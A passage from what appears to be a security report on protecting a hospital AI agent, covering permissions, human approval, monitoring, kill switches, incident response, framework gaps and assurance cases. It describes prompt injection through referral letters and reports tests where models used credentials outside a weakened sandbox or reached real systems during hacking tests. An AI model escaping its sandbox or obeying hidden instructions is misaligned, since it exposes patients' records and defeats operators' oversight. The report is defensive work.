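Limiting which records an agent can open matters more than improving its injection score. Suppose an attacker sends 100 letters and 35 of them fool the model. If each task can open only the referred patient's record, at most 35 patients are affected. But if the agent's account can open every record at 40 hospitals with 50,000 patients each, a single success could expose two million patients. Even a model as resistant as Gemini 4 Carbon would be fooled by two or three of the 100 letters.

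Resistance to injection also doesn't guarantee that a model stays within its permissions. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, the model had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. In tests published that November, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) reports on the Mythos 5.2 release in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

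The weakened sandbox gave the models more opportunity than they should normally have, so the 3.1 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary hospital work. The doubts about models that suspect a test also apply here.

Still, the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is a large improvement. It also shows why permissions shouldn't depend on a model's good conduct. If an operator's permissions had depended on it, the operator's security would have changed about thirteenfold between two versions of one model, with no change to its own software. The next version might be worse in some respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that this model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. If the gateway holds the credentials and the network blocks everything the task doesn't need, the hospital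 doesn't have to rely on the next version scoring well.

Few organisations have worked out permission frameworks for agents in detail. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked these frameworks third in importance among all AI security priorities.

### Approval, untrusted text and output checks

A person should approve any action that the hospital can't undo, such as sending a record outside the hospital or changing a prescription that a pharmacy fills automatically. Saving a draft doesn't need approval. Changing an appointment is in between, because staff can rebook it but the patient may already have travelled.

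The approval screen should show the actual recipient, files and number of patients, taken from the gateway. A summary written by the model is poor evidence, since a fooled model may describe the message as a routine reply. Refusing should also be easy, because most people will approve if approving takes one click and refusing means filling in a form.

Separating trusted from untrusted text starts with labels. The secretary's request is labeled trusted, while letters, web pages and incoming emails are labeled untrusted, even when they come from a clinic the hospital knows. Labels help a trained model, but it can still ignore them. A stronger design uses two models. The first has no tools. It reads the letter and fills in a form with the patient's number, the referring doctor, the specialty and the urgency. The second has the tools and sees only the form. Ordinary software checks that the patient's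 number is numeric and the specialty is on the list, which leaves very little room for a hidden instruction.

This design loses information. A referral letter may say that the patient is afraid of needles or can come only on Tuesdays, and no form has a field for everything. Adding a free-text box would let text from the letter reach the model with the tools again. A reasonable compromise is to show the full letter to the secretary and keep free text away from that model.

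Output checks examine what the agent is about to send or do. Simple rules work well for checking addresses, patient numbers and attachment sizes. A second model can look for subtler problems, such as a diagnosis described in words, but if it is a copy of the first and reads the same letter, an instruction hidden in the letter may fool both. The second model should receive the proposed message and the secretary's request, but not the letter.

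### Logs, limits and the off switch

For every task, the log should record the user, the agent's version, the documents it read, each tool request with its details, each refusal and each approval. The refusals are the most useful entries for run-time monitoring. When an agent working on one referral asks for another patient's record, something is wrong even though the permission check blocked the request, and a person should be alerted within minutes. Ordinary mistakes will cause some of these alerts. If there are fifty a day, staff will stop reading them, so the operator has to fix the common causes.

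Limits reduce the damage from attacks that the alarms miss. With a cap of 20 patient records per user per hour, an attack through one secretary's tasks can expose at most 20 patients if someone responds within the hour. The operator should set the cap based on a few weeks of normal use and let a hospital raise it quickly in an emergency.

Costs need a cap as well. An agent can get stuck repeating a task, or an attacker can keep it busy on purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens of input. At that price, an agent that rereads a 100,000-token record every ten seconds costs

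8,640 readings × 0.1 million tokens × $8 = $6,912 a day

The example operator runs its own model, so it would lose capacity instead of paying this bill, and 40 hospitals share that capacity.

The off switch belongs in the gateway, outside the model. Using it cancels the agent's credentials, which blocks the agent's access whatever the model outputs. Besides on and off, the switch needs a read-only setting so that doctors can keep using summaries while staff investigate a problem with email. Each hospital should be able to switch off its own agent without asking the operator. The gateway should also list half-finished tasks for staff to complete, because stopping the agent after it has cancelled an old appointment but before it has booked the new one would leave a patient with neither.

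### Responding to an incident

If the output check fails and a message containing 12 patients' records leaves a hospital, the order of the response steps matters because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence.

1. Set the agent to read-only at that hospital, or everywhere if nobody knows how far the problem extends.
2. Preserve the evidence.
3. Search the logs of all 40 hospitals for the same sender, address or pattern of requests.
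4. Tell the affected hospitals which records left and when, so that they can inform patients and regulators.
5. Restore the service from a release that resists this attack.

For the second step, the operator should save the log, the model's hash, the system prompt, the tool settings, the permissions in force, a copy of the documents the agent could search, and the original letter as a file, since a printout would lose the hidden text. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so investigators may have to repeat the task dozens of times in an isolated copy of the system to reproduce the failure.

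The operator should keep its list of the agent's actions for longer than six months, perhaps for two years, because old logs can reveal incidents that earlier searches missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident there, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and no further case of similar severity turned up. If Anthropic had kept its transcripts for only six months, the minimum that the EU AI Act will set for logs, the January incident might have stayed unknown.

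**Rolling back.** A release consists of a model, a system prompt, tool settings, permissions and a search index. Because the operator tested these together, it should give them one version number and restore them together. Before switching any hospital back, staff should check the signatures and repeat the attack that caused the incident. An older model may resist that attack but be weaker against others. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 5.5 percent of cases, nearly three times the rate for its successor. If the older release is weaker, the operator can restore it with fewer tools.

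A rollback also leaves some effects of an attack in place. It can't recall an email the agent has sent. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, they may contain a hidden instruction, which the restored model would read again. Chang and colleagues list "memory hygiene" among the protections for agents. Here, that means clearing any notes written since the attack began.

If ransomware encrypts the operator's systems, the operator can restore the model weights from an offline copy, because they don't change after release. The search index changes every hour, but the operator can rebuild it from the hospitals' records if the hospitals still have them. Tool settings and permissions are small files that people forget to back up, and nobody can safely restart the agent without them.

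*New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* (Poireault, 2026) describes RAID-AI, a free tool that covers part of the application layer. Behnaz Karimi and Yuvaraj Govindarajulu developed it over two years, and security teams use it to rate their own controls from zero to five. General controls include recovery, staff training and the protection of sensitive data, while AI-specific controls cover data, tools and run-time. Karimi says ransomware attacks on AI systems are slowly starting to happen, and mentions hackers who claimed in June 2026 to have stolen AI models from the drug company Novo Nordisk.

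RAID-AI does not connect to a company's systems or verify anything, so a recovery score of five means only that someone chose that score. It is most useful in a workshop where the engineer and the manager score separately and then compare their answers. Karimi hopes to develop a similar tool for agents, but for now the example operator has to cover its agent's permissions and notes another way.

The experts in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident response playbooks third in cost-effectiveness. That seems right for a company of the operator's size, since writing and rehearsing one takes only weeks.

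### Working without the agent

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper from December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is spreading through critical infrastructure faster than the means to protect it. AI needs power, water and telecommunications, and the organisations that supply them increasingly rely on AI, so a failure on either side can spread to the other. Pendleton et al. also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still struggle with. They want resilience measures adopted now, before the measures become too expensive.

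The warning about labour applies to a hospital. Suppose it receives 300 referral letters a day and a trained secretary needs six minutes for each. Without the agent, the letters take 30 hours, which is a full day's work for four people. If the hospital has moved three of its four secretaries to other jobs, the remaining secretary can't process every letter. But if a fifth of the letters are urgent, that secretary can process those in six hours. The fallback plan should therefore include a way for staff to recognise urgent letters without the agent, and the location of the blank forms.

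Staff also lose skills, and a secretary who joined after the hospital adopted the agent may never have processed a referral by hand. Working without the agent for half a day every three months would give staff practice and show which steps nobody remembers. Hospitals will object that they don't have the time, and the operator could offer a discount to those that do it.

It may also make sense to limit the agent during an emergency. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems built for the uncertainty in their training data struggle with cascading failures that go beyond it, and that their autonomy should be bounded. They write about AI that monitors and maintains physical infrastructure, but a hospital agent could have the same weakness during a flood or a mass-casualty accident, when unusual requests become correct. The hospital could switch the agent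 to read-only in a declared emergency and have staff assign beds.

### Before each release

The operator should repeat these checks for every release, including those that change only the system prompt or a tool.

| Release only if | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every action carries the identities of the agent and the user | 50 log entries, each traced to a person and a task |
| The agent's actual permissions match the approved list | Export from the gateway, compared line by line |
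| Hidden instructions in test letters get no record out | Results for this release, with the number of attempts per letter |
| No irreversible action goes through without approval | One attempt at each such action, with the log of the refusal |
| Limits stop excessive searches and costs | A test account that exceeds each limit |
| An alarm reaches someone who can act on it | A test alarm at 3 a.m., with the response time |
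| The off switch stops all actions within a minute | Timed test with tasks in progress |
| Staff can restore the previous release within an hour | Timed drill |
| Each hospital can handle urgent referrals by hand | Record of the last practice session |

A signed checklist can still describe controls that exist only on paper, like the supposedly offline test environment in Anthropic's incidents. Some signs are easy to spot:

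- The approval log has no refusals in three months, or people typically approve within two seconds.
- Only one engineer knows how to switch the agent off, and he is on holiday.
- The permissions document is a year old, and the agent has gained four tools since.
- Alarms go to a shared mailbox with 6,000 unread messages.
- The injection test used letters that the developers had also used in training.
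- The backup has never left the network that it is supposed to survive.

Human approval fails most quietly, because it depends on time that somebody has to provide. If a reviewer needs 90 seconds to check an action properly and can concentrate for six hours a day, one person can check

6 × 3,600 ÷ 90 = 240 actions a day

Suppose the agent carries out 2,000 actions a day at each of the 40 hospitals, or 80,000 in all. Checking every action would take 334 reviewers. If only irreversible actions need approval and they make up 1.5 percent of the total, each hospital has 30 to check, which takes one person about 45 minutes a day. Now suppose a new release lets the agent send letters to patients, and the irreversible share rises to 10 percent. Each hospital then has 200 actions to check, which takes five hours. A reviewer with only 45 minutes would have 13.5 seconds for each, so the hospital has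 to add reviewer hours before it turns the feature on.

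## Where existing frameworks leave gaps

A hospital's purchasing department will probably ask the example operator which security standard it follows. The operator can name several, but none covers everything from the grid connection to the agent, so it has to know what each one leaves out to give a useful answer.

### Four kinds of gap

People use the word "gap" for several different problems, and each needs a different remedy. The operator can tell them apart by taking one event at a time from its scoping table, such as "the grid connection fails for two days", and asking four questions about the documents it relies on:

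1. Does any document require a measure against this event? If not, there is no requirement, and the operator has to write one.
2. Would two assessors who saw the same evidence reach the same verdict? If not, the requirement has no test. It needs a number, a deadline or a named record.
3. Does anyone have to carry out the test? If not, the operator can make it compulsory in a contract.
4. Does the measure rely on something in another layer? If so, and no document covers the link, the requirements are unconnected. Staff from both layers have to test them together.

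The questions make sense in this order because a requirement must exist before anyone can test it. But the question about other layers always needs an answer, because two measures can each pass their own test and still fail when combined.

Suppose the generators pass their 48-hour test while the hospital servers run without interruption, and the attestation check, which releases the key to the weights only to approved machines, passes on an ordinary working day. Then, in a real outage, a battery unit fails and the hospital servers restart on generator power. They need the key again, but the operator has switched off the part of the site with the verification server that holds it. The energy plan lists the 6 megawatts that serve hospitals and the hardware plan lists the verification server, but nobody has compared the two plans. Restarting one hospital server during the generator test would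 have revealed the problem.

Starting from events takes longer than reading down a framework's list of controls, but the list contains only what its authors thought of.

### What the frameworks are called now, and how finished they are

The names of the American documents are changing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and "AI" with "SI". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". The web page for NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* now refers to "Generative SI", but the draft it links to still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. The new name doesn't restrict these documents to machines that surpass people.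 An operator that cites one in a contract should use its number, such as IR 8596 for the *Cyber SI Profile*, because the title may change.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, released in January 2023, is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI with twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions, as Dhiman (2026) describes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment, so version 1.0 is still the latest finished version.

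*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), or the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Comments closed in January 2026. NIST held three working sessions in April and May and is still reviewing the feedback.

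NIST's control overlays are at an earlier stage. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular use by selecting and explaining controls. NIST (2025) proposed a series of overlays for AI in August 2025, and NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline for one of them in January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, so it is little help with a hospital agent. The publications page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), updated the same month, listed a taxonomy of attacks but no overlay.

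ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It has 38 controls under nine objectives. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Because the standard governs the organisation's processes, the operator could hold a valid certificate while its current agent failed every injection test. ISO/IEC 27090 deals more directly with security threats to AI systems, but it is guidance, so a company cannot be certified against it. It was still a draft in 2025, and the operator should check its publication stage before citing it.

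The European standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI. According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, the standard has thirteen principles, covers AI systems from design to end of life, and addresses vendors, integrators and operators. It is more recent and more prescriptive than ENISA's 2023 framework. When Polemi and Praça wrote that framework, no method existed for evaluating AI products for security certification, and their survey of national authorities found low readiness.

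Three other documents are voluntary and in use: the AI Controls Matrix, RAND's 2026 guide, and the lists from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP's 2025 list for language models covers ten risks, including prompt injection, data poisoning and "excessive agency" (giving an agent more power than it needs). OWASP added a separate list for agents in December 2025. Both lists describe risks and suggest remedies, but they contain no pass-or-fail requirements for companies.

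### Coverage of the five layers

In the table, "detailed" means an engineer could carry out the measures as written, "general" means the document states an aim or outcome, and "elsewhere" means it leaves the layer to other standards. These ratings are judgements about scope, not effectiveness. The last two rows contain binding rules, and the others are voluntary for private companies.

| Document | Status | Energy | Hardware and data centre | Data | Model | Application |
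|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polemi and Praça | Final | Outage named as a threat | Elsewhere | General | General | General |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Final; successor in draft | Environmental impact only | Elsewhere | General | General | General |
| Cyber AI Profile | Draft | General | General | General | General | General |
| NIST control overlays | In preparation | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | In preparation | In preparation | In preparation |
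| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final, certifiable | None | General | General | General | General |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final | None | General | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed |
| AI Controls Matrix | Final | General | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed |
| OWASP lists | Final | None | None | Risks and advice | Risks and advice | Risks and advice |
| Hodgson and colleagues (RAND) | Final | Named as an input | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed |
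| EU AI Act | Binding, partly delayed | Energy use only | General, for the largest models | Detailed | General | General |
| NERC and PJM grid rules | Binding once approved | Detailed | None | None | None | None |

The table mostly shows strong coverage of applications and data, thinner coverage of hardware and almost none of energy, but each part of that summary needs a correction.

RAND's diagram of an AI system shows energy as an input to computing power, yet none of RAND's 15 families of controls covers energy. RAND may have partly inherited this gap from the threat lists it used to rank its controls. It weighted threats from OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and put the controls that reduce the most risk first. Both lists concern software and models and omit power cuts, so protecting against a power cut could not raise a control's rank.

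General security catalogues cover backup power. SP 800-53 has a control for emergency power, ISO/IEC 27001 has one for supporting utilities, and so does the Cloud Security Alliance's older cloud matrix, on which its AI matrix builds. An operator that combines an AI framework with one of these therefore has a backup power requirement, but it may be the wrong one. A company can satisfy the SP 800-53 control with batteries that last just long enough for an orderly shutdown, which would protect the servers but leave the hospitals without an agent. Only the grid rules cover how a site's batteries should react to a voltage dip.

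**Hardware.** Long-established standards cover data centres in depth, but they weren't written for sites that train leading AI models. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) compares widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrices, with the needs of these sites. Security teams usually inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a data centre, or as it passes between sections. In a training cluster, nearly all the traffic runs between accelerators, at very high volume, over a network that has no inspection points, so an operator can't meet a requirement to inspect it there.

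The Foundation for American Innovation also finds too little guidance on protecting checkpoints, and no shared vocabulary for events such as theft of weights or sabotage of a training run. Without shared terms, companies can't easily compare incidents. The analysis covers sites with a single owner and tenant that do only training, so it applies to only part of the example operator's building. The hospital servers are more like an ordinary data centre.

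**Data and applications.** Most of the frameworks cover these layers to some extent, but some of the advice is out of date. Polemi and Praça recommend enlarging the training set as much as possible to make it less susceptible to malicious samples. That was reasonable in 2023, but the later experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed that a backdoor can survive a large increase in clean data, so an operator could follow the advice perfectly and be no safer. The frameworks are also weak on agents, which are what the example operator sells. Dhiman compares ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act, and describes a widening gap between all three and agentic AI.

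### What the 69 percent figure measures

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) attempts to measure these shortcomings. It audits NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU's ALTAI (a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI) and a toolkit on AI and data protection from the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator.

Five researchers each read the three documents line by line, working alone, and recorded any recommendation that could weaken security if a company followed it as written. They then compared notes and dropped the items they couldn't agree on, which left 136 concerns. Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

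Many of the concerns are about requirements that provide no way to check whether they have been met. In NIST's framework, 52 of the 78 concerns involve an undefined process or ambiguous wording. For example, the framework refers to "acceptable limits" without specifying them, and to a component that "exceeds risk tolerances" without explaining when it does. The remedy can be simple. The ICO's toolkit recommends consulting a data protection officer, which the auditors first judged unenforceable. After talking to outside experts, they accepted that a company could make it enforceable by recording each consultation.

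The team scored each concern for risk:

risk = probability (1 to 5) × severity (1 to 4)

A likely problem of moderate severity scores 4 × 2 = 8. A rare catastrophe scores 2 × 4 = 8 as well, although a hospital would hardly treat them alike. From the ratings, the team calculated what it calls a compliance-security gap:

gap = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100

The published result for NIST's framework is 69.23 percent, which the paper describes as the share of identified risks left unaddressed. The calculation includes only flaws that the auditors found in the text and measures how serious they are. It can't show how much of AI security the framework covers, so the result doesn't mean that the framework deals with only 31 percent of AI risks. If NIST corrected all 29 concerns rated medium or low and changed nothing else, the framework would be better, but this figure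 would rise to 100 percent.

The published percentages also don't match the paper's own ratings:

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from those counts | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 56.41 percent for NIST. One of its tables also swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI, so the counts above follow the text. The team may have used a risk matrix for the counts and numerical cut-offs for the percentages. The three documents have almost equal counts, so there is little support for ranking the ICO toolkit worst.

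Four industry experts checked only a subset of the findings, chosen mainly from the highest-rated concerns. A concern passed if three of the four accepted it, and an expert could accept it as plausible without having seen such a problem. The paper illustrates its concerns with real incidents, including the 2015 breach at the health insurer Anthem and Cloudflare's 2017 data leak. Both happened before any of the three documents existed, so they are examples of harm but not evidence that companies suffer more of it when they follow the documents.

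ALTAI and the ICO toolkit were also never meant to be security standards. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge this and criticize companies that use such documents as if they were. For the example operator, the list of vague passages is more useful than the percentages because it shows where to fill in a number.

### The case for general frameworks

NIST worded its framework vaguely so that it could cover both a hospital assistant and a credit-scoring model, since no single testing interval suits both. It specified outcomes and left the methods open so that the framework would stay usable as the technology changed. Polemi and Praça similarly warn that an evaluation against fixed requirements can quickly go out of date. They see no need for new standards or laws, only for targeted guidelines and tools.

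Auditing each document in isolation is also a little unfair, since nobody expected companies to use them that way. Megas and colleagues note that NIST's AI framework refers readers to NIST's cybersecurity frameworks for security risks, and they don't intend their own profile to replace existing frameworks either. Hodgson and colleagues say the same of RAND's guide. Despite the gaps it lists, the Foundation for American Innovation considers the established standards effective in the settings they were designed for. It recommends starting from the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems and writing an overlay for training clusters.

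This defence answers many complaints that a requirement is missing, provided the operator actually uses the other documents. It is weaker for requirements with no test. A company that combines three documents, each requiring "appropriate" monitoring, still doesn't know how often to check its logs. If the framework doesn't set an interval because it is written for everyone, the operator has to choose one and put it where a hospital can see it. A specific interval, such as "every 15 minutes", makes the test useful because the operator can fail it.

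### Requirements that nothing connects

Specialists in different fields wrote the standards for AI, cloud computing and industrial control, and the assumptions behind those standards can conflict. *Lifecycle-Integrated Security for AI-Cloud Convergence in Cyber-Physical Infrastructure* (Rashid, Gurung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the power grid. NERC's cybersecurity standards assume a fixed boundary around the systems they protect, but cloud software starts and moves virtual machines automatically, so the boundary keeps changing. A utility that runs AI in the cloud can therefore violate the grid standards by following normal cloud practice.

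The paper also describes an invented grid operator that uses AI to forecast demand and trade electricity. The attack has three parts:

- A compromised device at a substation sends false frequency readings, so that the model underestimates demand.
- A flood of expensive requests slows the model's answers to 340 milliseconds, too late for the system that balances the grid.
- The trading agent, misled by the bad forecast, bids $9,000 per megawatt-hour when the market price is $42.

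OWASP's list covers poisoned data, excessive resource use and excessive agency separately, but it doesn't give grid operators a limit on the AI's response time. Rashid and colleagues derive one from the grid's control loop, which has 400 milliseconds to complete. They allow half of that for the AI and half for the network and equipment. If the model takes longer than 200 milliseconds, ordinary controls on the site take over. Because the limit depends on both layers, a specialist in only one would probably not have written it. Rashid and colleagues traced the attack scenario through their design and found that the defence stops it, but they did not build the system.

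Many companies try to connect frameworks with a crosswalk, a table that matches the clauses of one document to those of another. This saves work because one piece of evidence can be used for several frameworks. Dhiman warns that crosswalks also make the documents look interchangeable when they govern different things: the AI Act regulates a system and the companies responsible for it, NIST's framework covers a process, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation. If a hospital wants evidence that the agent resists hidden instructions, a crosswalk might lead it to an ISO clause about testing. But the certificate would show only that the operator has a testing procedure, and the hospital needs the test results for the current release.

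A crosswalk matches only requirements on the same subject, so it would not have paired the generator plan with the verification server.

### What experts would fix first

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society which work would most improve AI security, and published the ranking in July 2026. The table's right-hand column matches each priority to this report's layers.

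| Importance | Priority | Main layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states | All |
| 2 | Sharing of threat information and incidents | All |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents | Application |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Hardware |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Model development |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | All |
| 7 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | All |
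| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware module for weights | Hardware |
| 9 | Formal verification (mathematical proof) of security properties | Model development, application |
| 10 | Risk management framework for agents | Application |

A shared hub for security resources ranks first for cost-effectiveness, followed by specifications for high-quality red-teaming, incident response playbooks, the risk framework for agents, threat models for AI that attacks its own infrastructure, and information sharing. Of these six, only the agent framework and information sharing also appear in the importance table, so they are sensible places to start. The red-teaming specifications and the audit protocols would both help with requirements that have no test.

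No priority in the importance table is mainly about energy or data. Data might be missing because existing frameworks already cover it widely, but that can't explain why energy is missing. A more likely reason is that the experts came mostly from AI, cybersecurity, national security and policy. By contrast, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), which started from infrastructure, names power disruptions, physical attacks and cyberattacks as the most acute threats to AI data centres. An operator that took its priorities from only one of these publications could miss important threats.

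Commercial interests could also have influenced the ranking. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-founded a company whose products oversee agents. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured these interests. That is a good safeguard, but there were so few participants that the difference between third and sixth place may mean little.

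### A gap register for the example operator

The operator can now record, for each event in its scoping table, the best requirement it has found and what is still missing.

| Event | Best available requirement | Gap | What the operator adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid connection fails for two days | Emergency power in SP 800-53 | No requirement to keep the service running | 48 hours at 6 megawatts, written into the lease |
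| A technician takes drives that hold the weights | Data-centre controls in the AI Controls Matrix | A test that nobody must perform | A staged theft every year, also in the lease |
| A purchased batch contains planted examples | Cleaning of training data, from Polemi and Praça | No test | Filters must catch at least 980 of 1,000 marked documents |
| An employee copies the weights | Access control and logging, from RAND | A test that nobody must perform | An attempt to export a dummy file every three months |
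| Hidden instructions make the agent send out records | Prompt injection in OWASP's list | No requirement, only a risk and advice | No record may leave in 1,000 test letters, with 15 attempts each |
| Hospital servers restart on generator power | Separate rules for backup power and attestation | Unconnected requirements | One server restarts during every generator test |

The numbers in the last column are choices, and a hospital may want stricter ones. Even so, they give both sides something definite to debate, unlike an instruction such as "clean the training data."

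Each entry should include the document's number and version, because a revision can close a gap or open a new one. When NIST finishes its AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the operator should repeat the four questions for every event that relied on version 1.0, even if a crosswalk between the two versions shows no changes.

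## Joining the layers into one assurance case

In the earlier outage example, the generators and the attestation check each passed its own test, but the hospitals still lost their agent. An assurance case is meant to catch problems like this. It is a structured argument that links one top claim to evidence through sub-claims and covers all five layers at once.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, explains how separate reviews miss such problems. A security team may check a robot's software for familiar flaws while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. If neither checks whether a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously, the robot passes both reviews.

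### What each layer guarantees and assumes

The people responsible for each layer write two lists. One contains the guarantees that other layers may rely on, with numbers and conditions. The other contains the assumptions they make about everyone else. Someone from outside the five teams then tries to match every assumption to a guarantee. This is part of the result for the example operator:

| Layer | Guarantees | Assumes | Who guarantees the assumption |
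|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 6 megawatts for 48 hours without the grid | Training stops ten seconds into an outage | Model development, which runs the training jobs |
| Hardware and data centre | Only approved machines receive the key to the weights | The verification server has power during an outage | Energy, once the generator plan includes it |
| Data | Users receive only the records they may see | The user's identity is genuine | Application, with the hospitals' login systems |
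| Model development | The released model is the one that passed the tests | Nobody can forge a signature | Nobody |
| Application | The agent's credentials expire after a few minutes | The servers' clocks agree | Nobody |

If the gateway's clock is ten minutes fast after a restart, the gateway rejects every new credential, and the agent stops even though the power, servers and model all work. This is easy to fix with two time sources and a person responsible for them. The assumption about signatures is much harder to deal with, because no team at the operator can guarantee it.

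A match also requires both teams to mean the same thing by the same figure. The energy plan allows 6 megawatts for everything the hospital service needs, but the cooling calculation uses 6 megawatts for the servers alone. At the site's power usage effectiveness of 1.2, the service needs 7.2 megawatts in total if its servers draw 6. Over 48 hours that is about 346 megawatt-hours instead of 288, so the generators could pass their test and still run short of fuel.

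Some guarantees about a system's individual parts stop holding when the parts are combined. Banerjee and colleagues cite research in which models designed to preserve privacy leaked data once they ran alongside other software.

The four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking tests illustrate the risk of an unmatched assumption. Anthropic ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in such tests and reasonable if the test environment is isolated, but these environments were not. The same partner had built the tests in all four cases, so one outside check of its environments might have prevented all four incidents.

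### The claim tree

The top claim needs limits, or nobody can test it. Kapusta and colleagues word theirs so that it applies only within a system's defined scope and rules out only unacceptable risks, since no system is free of risk. The example operator could claim the following: "Until the next release, the agent gives patient records only to people entitled to see them, against attackers up to OC3, and stays available through a two-day grid failure." The tree below that claim begins like this:

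1. Only entitled people obtain records.
   - The record store refuses requests from other hospitals. Evidence: all 1,560 cross-hospital tests.
   - Hidden instructions get no record out. Evidence: 1,000 test letters, with 15 attempts each.
   - The hospitals use the model that passed the tests. Evidence: matching hashes. Assumption: nobody can forge a signature.
2. The agent stays available for two days without the grid.
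   - The generators carry the servers and their cooling. Evidence: a 48-hour run at 7.2 megawatts.
   - A server that restarts receives its key again. Evidence: a restart during that run.
   - The clocks agree. Evidence: none yet.
3. The tree covers the events that matter. Evidence: the scoping table, last year's incidents, and a reviewer's attempt to name a missing event.

The third branch has a parallel in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its argument about misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Without a claim like the seventh, reviewers could check every branch of a tree without asking whether it leaves out any threats.

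Kapusta and colleagues want developers to decide what evidence will count, and who may accept it, before they begin testing. An operator that chose its evidence afterwards could leave out the tests that went badly.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose that three safeguards protect patient records from a hidden instruction and that each fails 1 time in 10. If they are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000. Now suppose that all three run in the same gateway, and that a bug there defeats them all in 1 case in 50. In the other 49 cases they still fail independently:

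1/50 + (49/50 × 1/1,000) = 0.02098, or about 1 in 48

The bug makes a complete failure about 21 times as likely. It also determines which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change | All safeguards fail together |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 48 |
| Each of the three fails half as often | 1 in 50 |
| A fourth safeguard in the same gateway | 1 in 50 |
| The bug occurs half as often | 1 in 91 |
| A fourth safeguard that the bug doesn't affect | 1 in 477 |

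Testing the safeguards separately would hardly reveal the problem, because the bug raises each one's failure rate only from 10 to 11.8 percent, and in 100 tests that difference looks like chance. The operator has to send each attack through all three safeguards and count how often one gets past them all. It needs about 140 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attack get past all three.

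For stack layers that must all work, the operator multiplies the chances of success instead. If it is 95 percent confident in each of five layers, and their failures are independent, its confidence in the whole is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Shared causes have the opposite effect here too. If they made all five layers fail at the same times, the service would work 95 percent of the time, compared with only 75 percent if no two failures coincided. Shared causes are still a risk, because an event that stops the whole stack may also stop the safeguards and backups.

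### Where the example operator's safeguards share a cause

| Shared cause | What fails together | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud region | Standby servers, backups and the spare copy of the logs | Keep the backups and logs in another region |
| One identity provider (the service that checks logins) | Hospital logins, both approvals for exporting weights, access to the off switch | An emergency account for the off switch that works without it; approvals confirmed with separate physical keys |
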